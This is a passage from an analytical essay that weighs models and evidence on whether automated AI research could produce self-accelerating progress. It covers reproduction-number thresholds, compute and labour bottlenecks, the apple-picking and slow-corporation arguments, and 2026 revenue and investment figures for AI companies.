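Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper published in September, arrives at a closely related condition by asking what happens to one small improvement in AI. If it leads to a larger improvement in the next round of development, progress feeds on itself. If it leads to a smaller one, the effect fades. Epidemiologists use the same idea when they ask how many people each infected person goes on to infect. Burtsev's reproduction number is:

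R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here, a is how much a gain in capability would raise research productivity if nothing limited the effect. χ (chi) is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next AI system after losses in testing and training, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. In Jones's equation, σ corresponds to β, and χ × a corresponds to λ × s. Both conditions have a threshold of 1.

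Separating χ from a shows how a company could cross the threshold without a better model. With illustrative values of 3 for a, 2 for σ and 0.5 for χ, the reproduction number is 0.75. If the company got better at checking AI-written code and using it in new models, χ might rise to 0.8, which would raise the reproduction number to 1.2.

How fast AI improves on benchmarks is weak evidence of whether the reproduction number is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, extra money, chips or staff make AI improve faster, but they also bring the harder problems sooner, so the reproduction number doesn't change. Conversely, a company with a reproduction number just above 1 might see so little acceleration at first that nobody could distinguish it from ordinary progress. Measuring whether each gain in AI's research ability produces a larger gain in the next generation would be more informative.

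Burtsev also accounts for the delay before an improvement starts to help with further research. However fast the research becomes, each gain can multiply only once per development cycle. If the reproduction number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, a small gain can grow to at most 2.25 times its original size in a year. Companies would have to shorten the cycle to speed up this growth.

The threshold can also apply to a group of laboratories. Suppose two laboratories each have an internal reproduction number of 0.7, so each one's improvements would fade on their own. If each improvement at one laboratory also leads to an average of 0.4 improvements at the other, through published papers or shared tools, the combined number is 1.1. The two together would then have a self-sustaining loop that neither would see in its own records.

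This model shows which quantities matter, but it doesn't provide evidence of how large they are. Burtsev says that no direct measurements constrain the main parameters and that he chose their values to illustrate different outcomes.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad argues that supporters of the intelligence explosion hypothesis have not justified their assumptions about growth. He criticizes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which AI's intelligence grows at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond human intelligence. He says a claim this unusual needs strong evidence.

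Thorstad thinks AI systems that do research will still face diminishing returns, because these come from the research problems rather than from the people who work on them. If earlier researchers have already made the easy discoveries, even a more capable researcher has to look for harder ones. He accepts that AI systems can cope better than people with a growing body of knowledge, but he thinks that growth is only a small part of the difficulty.

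This argument is correct, but it doesn't show that r is below 1. The equations above already assume that ideas get harder to find, and Thorstad acknowledges that many of his opponents' models do too. The disagreement is about whether AI's research ability can grow faster than the difficulty of finding ideas, and for how long.

Thorstad is more persuasive on how long accelerating growth would last. His example is world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. A model published in 1960 projected that it would become infinite by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites has population leveling off at around 11 billion by 2100. An estimate of r from past data could fail in the same way if r falls as AI improves.

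For computer vision, the data cover about 13 doublings of efficiency. A million-fold improvement in AI would take another 20 doublings, so assuming that r stays constant over that range goes well beyond the evidence. Forethought agrees that r must eventually fall to zero, because there is a physical limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. But it sees no good reason to expect that limit to be just above human ability. The first AI able to automate AI research will probably need far more computation to train than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.

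Thorstad also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers's claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in skill at designing AI. Chalmers points to Alan Turing, whose advantage over an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Many of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers. This is a good objection, but the estimates of r for software don't depend on Chalmers's example.

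### The rising cost of each unit of progress

Sceptics also argue that each further unit of progress takes more resources than the last. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power produced only linear gains in performance. Similarly, a gain of 45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index takes about 1,000 times as much effective compute.

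Whether these gains count as slow depends on the scale. In chess's Elo system, a player who leads by 400 rating points should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A program that gains 400 rating points a year therefore improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold each year, although its rating rises in a straight line. The general condition doesn't depend on the scale, because changing the units of capability raises one response and lowers the other by the same proportion.

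The cost of improving algorithms also depends on whether the company is paying for human researchers or for computing power to run AI researchers. In Forethought's simple model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency always takes more papers than the last. But if the number of papers rises by half each time, each doubling takes a quarter less time than the last on the same chips, because those chips can now run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore needs less computing power, even though it takes more research. A record of rising research budgets can't settle whether better AI will find improvements faster than they get harder to find, because it mostly comes from a period when the researchers were people, whose salaries don't fall as algorithms become more efficient.

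Thorstad's case is strongest against a prolonged explosion. He allows that diminishing returns may not severely threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". Compressing a few years of AI progress into several months might require going only that far. It could happen even with r somewhat below 1, if automation increased research effort enough at the start.

### The apple-picking model

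The models discussed so far assume that more research effort always produces more progress, even if each addition helps less than the last. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) question this assumption for current AI agents, which they compare to apple-picking robots that soon run out of fruit within reach. METR later used the same analogy for its NanoGPT results.

In this model, one agent might do as much as a person working for a week, but two agents do much less than two people. From a very loose reading of the evidence from March 2026, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents can contribute a total of about a month of professional work to a typical optimisation problem. After that, further progress needs a better AI model or better software around it.

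An agent's results therefore depend on what other agents have already done. An agent may find many improvements in code that only people have worked on, but a second agent of the same ability will then find few more. A large gain on fresh code, such as the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test of Claude, is a poor guide to what agents would achieve on code they had already improved.

The apple-picking model weakens the feedback from running more copies of an AI. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and they also make it cheaper to run, so a company can run more copies. Cunningham and colleagues treat these as two separate loops. The loops add together, so cheaper copies could push progress over the threshold even if more capable models alone could not. But if extra copies find nothing new, any acceleration has to come from more capable models.

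Progress would then come in jumps. Each new model would find the improvements it was capable of finding, and the company would have to wait for the next model to make much more progress. Whether the jumps grew larger would depend on how much harder the improvements could be for each new model to still find them, and on how many improvements remained at that level of difficulty. Ten times as many chips for running agents would make each jump happen sooner but wouldn't make it larger.

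A month of work on one problem could still be valuable if a company has many separate problems. If agents could contribute a month's progress to each of 1,000 programs used in training, the company would gain the equivalent of more than 80 years of one person's work. But it would get this gain only once per generation of models, and some of the programs may matter very little to overall efficiency.

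The model fits METR's results well, but those results cover only one problem and a few AI systems. People kept finding improvements to the same program at a roughly constant cost, so there were evidently still good ideas that the agents could not find. If newer models can find them, agents will be able to keep making progress on the same problem for longer. Researchers could test this directly by giving each new generation of models the code that the previous generation had finished improving, and measuring whether the further gains grow or shrink.

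## Whether computing power, training time or human work would hold research back

The condition for acceleration, r > 1, assumes that research effort grows in step with the number of AI researchers. But running more AI researchers on the same chips does not add computing power for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took only 10 per cent.

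### Complements and substitutes

If every improvement to an algorithm takes a week of a researcher's time and one large experiment, labour and experiments are perfect complements. A company that gets 100 times as much AI labour but can run no more experiments then makes no more improvements than before. If careful reasoning could replace any experiment, labour and experiments would be perfect substitutes, and the same increase in labour might raise output about 50-fold.

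The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures where the truth lies between these extremes. (It has nothing to do with the σ in Burtsev's reproduction number.) Suppose wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computing power. If companies respond by using 2 per cent more computing power per worker, σ is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Whitfill and Wu put σ into a standard production function:

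research effort = [a × E^ρ + (1−a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

E is experiment compute, L is research labour from people and AI systems, and a is the weight on compute. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^a × L^(1−a). The table gives results when both inputs have equal weight, E stays fixed and research effort starts at 1.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
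|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that no amount of labour can raise. As a company approaches it, each gain in algorithmic efficiency still adds AI researchers, but they add almost nothing to research effort. The next improvement is still harder to find, so progress slows. In the model, this slowdown is avoided only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

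If σ is above 1, the condition is still r > 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight has to exceed 1, which can be much harder to meet. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of about two-thirds. That cuts the effective return to research to about a third of r, which puts it below 1. To meet the condition with that weight, r would have to be above about 3.

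### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year. They took headcounts from a business database, wages from financial statements and job advertisements, and the price of computing power from chip rental rates. They then measured how much computing power per employee rose as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

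One version of the production function uses raw experiment compute. The other uses the number of experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs, on the grounds that researchers need bigger tests as models get bigger.

| Data or method | σ using raw compute | σ using near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
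| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The main estimate of σ is −0.10, and although the model doesn't allow a negative σ, the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour and computing power therefore look like strong substitutes in one version and near-perfect complements in the other. The results differ because the price of a unit of computing power fell steeply, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power. This suggests substitution if computing power became cheaper, but if it became more expensive, it suggests that companies can't do without it.

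Neither version is clearly right. The raw-compute version has better data, but adding the size of training runs to the calculation completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that version were correct. The raw-compute result is also less robust than Whitfill and Wu suggest. They describe the results as qualitatively similar in every check, but 0.89 is below 1 while the main estimate is above it, and 0.89 is too close to 1 to settle which side is correct.

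The near-frontier version has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments is experiment compute divided by training compute, so under this assumption it never changes in their data, and the estimate depends entirely on changes in headcount. Using the wrong fraction would do no harm if the true fraction stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed a lot.

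They also treat all workers as equally able, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest a trial that gives research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute. This would be expensive, though using AI labour could make it cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

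### Getting more from each experiment

There are no good estimates for AI, so sceptics have borrowed estimates from other industries. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that the same value in AI research, with equal weights, would limit progress to about six times its current pace. Estimates from across the economy imply ceilings between about 2 and 100 times the current pace.

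Forethought finds most of these ceilings implausibly low. A ceiling of six would mean that trillions of AI researchers, all far more capable than any person, could never improve algorithms ten times as fast as people do now. These researchers could design better experiments, test ideas on smaller models, and stop a test as soon as it was clearly failing. A washing machine factory with too many workers has no comparable way to save on machinery. The economic studies also cover small changes, typically a doubling of the ratio of labour to capital, and don't measure what happens when workers become much cleverer or faster.

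Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. I would be more cautious if the new methods needed long experiments to prove that they worked, since thinking faster wouldn't shorten the experiments.

The most direct reply is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. If algorithmic efficiency doubles, a company can train twice as many test models of a given ability on the same chips. Labour and experiments then both grow in proportion to efficiency, and so does research effort, whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is again r > 1.

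Efficiency gains let researchers run more useful experiments with the same computing power only if tests on models of a fixed ability remain informative. If researchers need tests close to the size of the largest training runs, the gains cancel out, because they improve the test and the full run equally. Some ideas need to be tested on large models. A model as weak as GPT-2 can't follow a long chain of reasoning, so researchers would have learned little from tests on it about how to train today's reasoning models.

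Forethought replies that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If these experiments were a hard limit, algorithmic progress should have slowed. It also argues that companies need only one route to better AI that avoids the limit, such as better software around a model.

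Forethought's best guess is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, lies between 0.83 and 1, and that compute would therefore do little to limit research until a late stage. But the value of σ within this range makes a noticeable difference even in the early stages. If labour and compute have equal weights, 1,000 times the labour raises research effort 10-fold when σ is 0.83 and 32-fold when it is 1. With 100,000 times the labour, research effort rises 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute will at some point grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware.

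### The slow corporation

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, ask how much a company would suffer if its researchers were slower, fewer and less able. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power, measured in H100-years (one H100 chip running for a year).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
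|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Ability | Nobody above the median at a leading AI company | Similar to a leading AI company that has hired quickly | All world-class |
| Total computing power | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year of work by AI researchers who think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. If losing so much labour slows research at least tenfold, they argue, gaining as much should speed it up by a similar factor. Their best guess is that AutomatedCorp would progress 20 times as fast as NormalCorp. They allow for crowding by multiplying staff by 50 for AutomatedCorp but dividing it by only five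 for SlowCorp.

They recognise that the two changes may not be symmetrical. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water would grow far less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water wouldn't help much. Similarly, in the production function with σ at 0.71 and equal weights, a 50-fold cut in labour reduces research effort to a fourteenth, while a 50-fold increase raises it only 3.5 times. A sceptic can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be crippled and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

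Greenblatt and Lifland doubt that today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping. Computing power for AI research has grown more than 10 million-fold since 2012 without a shortage of staff making it useless. They also imagine aliens whose researchers are 50 times slower than ours. The aliens could argue that speeding their researchers up to human speed wouldn't help, and they would be wrong.

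However, computing power has grown gradually since 2012, and researchers changed their methods along the way. SlowCorp would suddenly have more than 600,000 chips per researcher and no methods for using them. A company that had always had few staff and plentiful chips would have automated much of its testing long ago, so it would do better than SlowCorp. The loss from slowing researchers down may therefore be smaller than it first appears, and so may the gain from speeding them up. The comparison helps expose inconsistent beliefs, but the figures of 10 and 20 are guesses.

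AutomatedCorp also starts with an advantage in experiments. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that by then about 100 H100s could train a model roughly as capable as GPT-4 in a week. A company with 10 million such chips could use a tenth of them to do 10,000 of these training runs at once. Whether that would be enough depends on how well results from small models carry over to large ones.

### Algorithmic gains that depend on scale

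An earlier study estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find where this gain came from in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and in combination, and measured how much more computing power it then needed. At this scale, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain. Adding others from published research brought the total to less than 100-fold.

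Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they compared models of different sizes. Before the Transformer, many language models used a design called the LSTM. To reach a modest standard of text prediction, their Transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's computing power. At a higher standard it needed 1/29, and they project about 1/77 at the scale of training runs in 2017. The advantage from this single discovery kept growing as companies bought more chips.

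In the full reconstruction, efficiency rises 3,360-fold by 2023. The move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text together explain a factor of about 1,300, and everything else explains a factor of about 2.6. These figures extrapolate far beyond the experiments, in which the largest model had only 29 million parameters.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the progress that looks like a steady stream of discoveries came from training runs growing about fourfold a year. A company with a fixed supply of chips would lose that part of the progress, however many AI researchers it had. This would also weaken Forethought's argument based on the past decade. Algorithmic progress may have continued despite fewer near-frontier experiments because larger training runs made existing discoveries more valuable.

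The study's findings on small experiments are less discouraging. Most of the later changes to the Transformer gave about the same proportional benefit at every size tested, so small tests would have been a good guide to their value. But OpenAI's influential 2020 advice on how to balance model size against the amount of training text was wrong, and later researchers traced the error partly to the small models it was based on. AI researchers with plenty of time could correct for some such errors, but they would still need occasional large runs to find out which small results didn't hold at larger sizes.

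### Training time and data

Computing power also limits how quickly a company can turn discoveries into a better model. According to Forethought, the two main obstacles to a software-driven explosion are the months needed to train each new generation of models and the fixed supply of chips for experiments. If every training run takes 100 days, a company can train at most three or four generations a year, even if its AI researchers find enough improvements for thirty.

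The company could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training. Suppose it starts a new generation each time algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled, and each run lasts half as long as the one before. Effective compute then doubles with each generation instead of quadrupling. If the first run takes 100 days, the next two take 50 and 25, and any number of runs would fit into 200 days. But training consists of steps that have to happen in order, so runs can't get shorter for ever.

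Some improvements don't require training a new model. A company can write better software around an existing model, make it cheaper to run, or train it further on particular tasks. These gains could keep progress going between generations of models, though they probably wouldn't be large enough to replace a new one.

The effect of a shortage of good data is harder to assess because researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's claim that "most algorithmic progress is data progress". But Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates that better data selection contributed at most a threefold gain, which they consider too uncertain to include in their total.

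The kind of data matters more than the amount. According to Cunningham and colleagues, filtering out poor training text probably gives a one-time boost. Data for the later stages of training may be easier to expand, because AI systems can help build practice tasks and check the answers. This works well for programming and mathematics. For work whose results can only be seen in the real world, such as running a business, a shortage of data could hold AI back even as it kept getting better at improving algorithms.

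### Work that still needs people

AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected the engineering in their work to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Cunningham and colleagues report that leading models in 2026 generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but often fail at complex debugging.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much the remaining work matters. If a share h of the work can't go any faster and everything else goes s times as fast, then:

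total speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1−h)/s)

| Share that can't be accelerated | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10 per cent | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1 per cent | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If a project used to take 100 days, and 10 of those days are human work that can't be shortened, the speed-up stays below 10 times however fast AI does the rest. Once AI does its part quickly, making it even faster has little effect. Cutting the human share of the work from 10 to 1 per cent helps far more, because it raises the limit from 10 times to 100 times.

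The law assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks, as in the case where σ is zero. But a company could choose projects that need less human judgement, or move staff from automated work to the tasks that remain. If the limit is hours of human work, the calculation already assumes that staff move. When people do only a tenth of each project, the same staff can complete ten times as many projects, but only if every staff member can do the tasks that AI can't. Few programmers may be good at deciding what a company should research next.

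### Growth spurts

Partial automation could also cause the temporary growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In their model, training an AI system involves two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve and A₂ the efficiency of the other, overall efficiency A is:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose the two processes start out using equal amounts of computing power. Making the second process 10 times as efficient makes the whole 1.8 times as efficient. The second process then uses only an eleventh of the total computing power, so another 1 per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by only about 0.09 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent at the start. Even if it needed no computing power at all, overall efficiency would only be double its starting level. The feedback loop therefore weakens as AI improves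 the second process, because that process accounts for a shrinking share of the computing power used.

A spurt can also end because an algorithm is close to its limit. If the code that controls a chip's calculations already uses half of the chip's capacity, no AI researcher can make it more than twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still improve a lot.

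Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work where checking a result takes few resources, such as making models faster to run, and less with new architectures, which take many resources to test. In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, a new architecture was the largest single source of progress. AI might therefore speed up much of a company's daily work long before it speeds up the discoveries that have mattered most. If it later became good at designing architectures too, progress could speed up again.

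## How wide use of AI pays for more chips, data and research

A shortage of chips can hold back AI research, but a company can buy more chips if customers pay enough for its AI systems. It can then use those chips to build better systems, which bring in more money. This economic feedback loop requires deployment, meaning wide use of AI outside the company that made it. However good a system is, it earns nothing directly if the company uses it only for its own research.

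Revenue can speed up progress by paying for the compute used in training, inference and experiments. A company can also pay specialists to write practice tasks, and learn from the tasks on which its systems fail customers. Some useful data doesn't exist yet. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that scientists and inventors have to collect new observations from the real world, and that AI systems may have to as well. Collecting observations costs far more than copying text from the internet.

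The economic loop is slower than the software loop. Suppose a company needs three months to build better algorithms into a new model, but 18 months to turn a better model into revenue and then into working chips, because it has to find customers, order the chips and prepare a data centre. If each cycle of either loop made research 20 per cent more productive, six cycles of the software loop would nearly triple productivity in 18 months, while the economic loop would add only 20 per cent. Investors can shorten the delay by paying for chips before the revenue arrives.

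The slower loop, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips, can still keep the faster loop of algorithmic improvement from stalling. If some algorithms improve results only in larger training runs, more chips would allow gains that a fixed supply would not.

### Software, chip technology and chip production

AI could also help design and manufacture the chips. Davidson and colleagues describe three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* and estimate how far each could raise effective compute before it approached physical limits. They call their numbers very rough.

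| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to raise effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | All research and engineering at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50 per cent | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | All research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Months to adapt factories, and many months to make the new chips | 65 per cent | 10⁶-fold |
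| Chip production | All the labour of building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | 80 per cent | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software first, because AI companies can observe their own work and generate the training data they need. Chip engineers' work is harder to automate, because they often pass on their knowledge from master to apprentice and run many of their experiments in the physical world. Chip production would come last because it needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly.

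A new chip design can go into production within weeks, but it takes much longer to make enough chips to matter. Nvidia's revenue from AI chips had been doubling about every 12 months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate that factories would need about a year to make as many new chips as already exist. An AI company could get enough new chips for its largest training run sooner by giving that run a bigger share of the supply.

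The slowest loop is also the most likely to accelerate. If robots can build everything needed to make robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as many of both. If the robots' design also improves, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials would work against this, although Davidson and colleagues argue that innovation has historically more than made up for such shortages.

The three loops lead to three types of intelligence explosion. A software explosion requires only better algorithms. If those aren't enough, software and chip technology together could drive what Davidson and colleagues call an AI-technology explosion, which they think has a 75 per cent chance of accelerating and room for a 10¹⁸-fold increase. A full-stack explosion uses all three loops. They give it a 90 per cent chance of accelerating and room for a 10²³-fold increase, or about 10³²-fold if industry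 captured all the Sun's energy.

These percentages assume that AI has already automated all the work in the loop and that regulation or conflict doesn't interfere. The 90 per cent therefore applies to an economy in which robots mine the ore and build and run the factories. No such economy exists, so the figure is not a forecast that a full-stack explosion will happen.

The estimates of how much room is left for improvement are even less certain. For software, Davidson and colleagues assume that the first AI as able as a top human takes 10²⁹ calculations to train. A person learns with the equivalent of about 10²⁴, so matching human efficiency would give a 100,000-fold gain. They guess that algorithms could improve a further ten-million-fold beyond the brain's efficiency. For chips, they expect only a 100-fold improvement from current technology. The rest of their estimated improvement would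 require new technology that approaches Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computing.

They consider three sequences plausible. In the gradual sequence, software and chip design are too weak to accelerate progress by themselves, so a full-stack explosion starts at roughly the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up as factories and robots multiply. In the bumpy sequence, software improves by a factor of about 1,000, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the rapid sequence, software improves at least a million-fold within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and construction before the stall becomes noticeable.

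### A network of research fields

The loops reinforce each other because better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends Jones's model to a network of research sectors, in which research and automation in one sector make researchers in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research in every sector. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its percentage rate keeps rising, if these technological and economic loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

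Growth in a network accelerates if the dominant eigenvalue, a single number that combines the strength of every link, is above 1. Suppose a network has two sectors, software and chips. A 1 per cent improvement in software raises the yearly output of software improvements by 0.7 per cent and of chip improvements by 0.8 per cent. A 1 per cent improvement in chips raises the yearly output of chip improvements by 0.7 per cent and of software improvements by 0.2 per cent.

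Each sector alone would slow down, because 0.7 is below 1. The links between them add the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.4, so the combined strength is 1.1 and both accelerate. This requires links in both directions. If better chips did nothing for software, the combined strength would fall back to 0.7, however much software helped chip design.

This explains why a little automation outside AI research can matter so much. The 2026 paper by Davidson and colleagues includes a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and only 5 per cent automation in the other sectors, growth becomes infinite in the equations within six years. Tasks that AI can't yet do don't prevent this if automation spreads to them fast enough.

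An explosion of this kind can start slowly. Suppose technology takes about 14 months to double the first time and each later doubling takes 20 per cent less time, so that infinitely many doublings would fit into six years. In the first year or two, an observer could easily mistake this for ordinary fast progress. Technology would be about nine times better than at the start after three years, about 260 times better after five years, and more than 2,000 times better six months later.

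The six years in this result begin only once software research is fully automated. The calculation also applies recent trends to an economy that would be very different from the recent one. The more useful finding is that a software feedback loop too weak to accelerate by itself doesn't rule out an explosion.

### The condition with money included

Cunningham and colleagues turn the same mathematics into a condition for AI companies. It adds up three terms, and progress in algorithms accelerates if the total is above 1:

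- **The software loop.** The faster ideas get harder to find, the smaller this term is.
- **Money for training.** More capable AI raises output, which pays for training compute and data, which make AI more capable.
- **Money for research.** Better algorithms make AI more capable and so raise output, which pays for experiment and inference compute, which lead to better algorithms.

If the software loop contributes 0.6, the other two need to contribute more than 0.4 between them for the total to exceed 1. If AI had no effect on output, both would be zero and only the software loop would contribute. The training term is unusual because it doesn't involve algorithms. If that term were above 1, companies could keep accelerating AI progress just by buying chips and data.

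"Output" can mean one company's revenue or a whole economy's production. The difference matters because one company can double its chip order without much effect on the price, but if every company tries to, they mostly bid up the price until factories expand. The condition also assumes that a 1 per cent rise in output adds 1 per cent to the yearly supply of new chips and data.

Cunningham and colleagues haven't estimated the two economic terms, partly because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower. But their other figures allow a rough test of the term for training. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 ECI points. Leaving data aside, the term is therefore above 1 only if a 15-point gain raises revenue at least tenfold.

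Revenue would have had to rise about 12-fold for the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) and Claude Opus 4.8. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic more than quadrupled in 2025 to $30 billion, then reached $105 billion by August 2026. That is roughly 15 times the rate at the start of 2025.

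Revenue therefore passed the threshold only if better models caused nearly all of its growth. If other causes, such as customers' growing familiarity with AI and larger sales teams, would have raised revenue by just 25 per cent anyway, better models account for only a 12-fold increase, and the training term is no longer above 1. Those causes probably raised revenue by more than that, so the term is likely below 1, but it could still be large enough to help a weak software loop pass the threshold.

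### Revenue and losses in 2026

If the economic loop were producing self-sustaining acceleration, revenue's percentage growth rate would probably rise. The table gives revenue in billions of dollars, with quarterly figures for OpenAI and a nine-month total for Anthropic from Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* (2026). Anthropic's figures for the first two quarters are calculated from that total and its third-quarter growth.

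| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.7 | about 4.7 | about 10.4 | |
| Second | 6.7 | about 11.5 | about 18.2 | 75 per cent |
| Third | 10.0 | 17.0 | 27.0 | 48 per cent |

Revenue growth slowed to 48 per cent in the third quarter, but at that rate revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year, slightly faster than in 2025. Three quarters are too few to establish a trend. The slowdown came from Anthropic, whose growth fell from more than 140 per cent to about 47 per cent, while OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

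The companies' revenue figures are not directly comparable, because Anthropic counts sales through cloud partners as its own revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them. Reports based on unnamed sources can also be badly wrong. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion in October. The earlier figure, $20 billion higher, would have made OpenAI's growth look much faster than it was.

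Revenue doesn't yet cover operating costs at OpenAI or Anthropic. The Russian news report *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026) gives third-quarter operating losses of $10.9 billion at OpenAI and $567 million at Anthropic. Revenue therefore covered about 70 per cent of their combined operating costs, but less than half of OpenAI's.

Investors make up the difference because they expect much larger revenue later. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, investors valued it at about $1.8 trillion. At that price, selling new shares worth 2 per cent of the company would raise $36 billion, more than it earned from customers in the first nine months of the year. AI companies can therefore buy chips with investors' money long before revenue from customers would cover them. But a fall in share prices would make chips harder to afford, which could interrupt the loop even if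 AI kept improving.

### Chips, electricity and building sites

Much of the spending on chips comes from large technology firms that own data centres. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that capital spending by five of them, including Amazon, rose from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, an average increase of 49 per cent a year. The forecast for 2026 is about seven times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, although the five firms also use their data centres for other business.

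Computing power has grown faster than spending, at about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. If spending accounts for a factor of 1.5, better chips and a shift of budgets towards AI account for the remaining factor of 2.2. If spending levelled off, capacity would therefore keep growing for some time, but more slowly.

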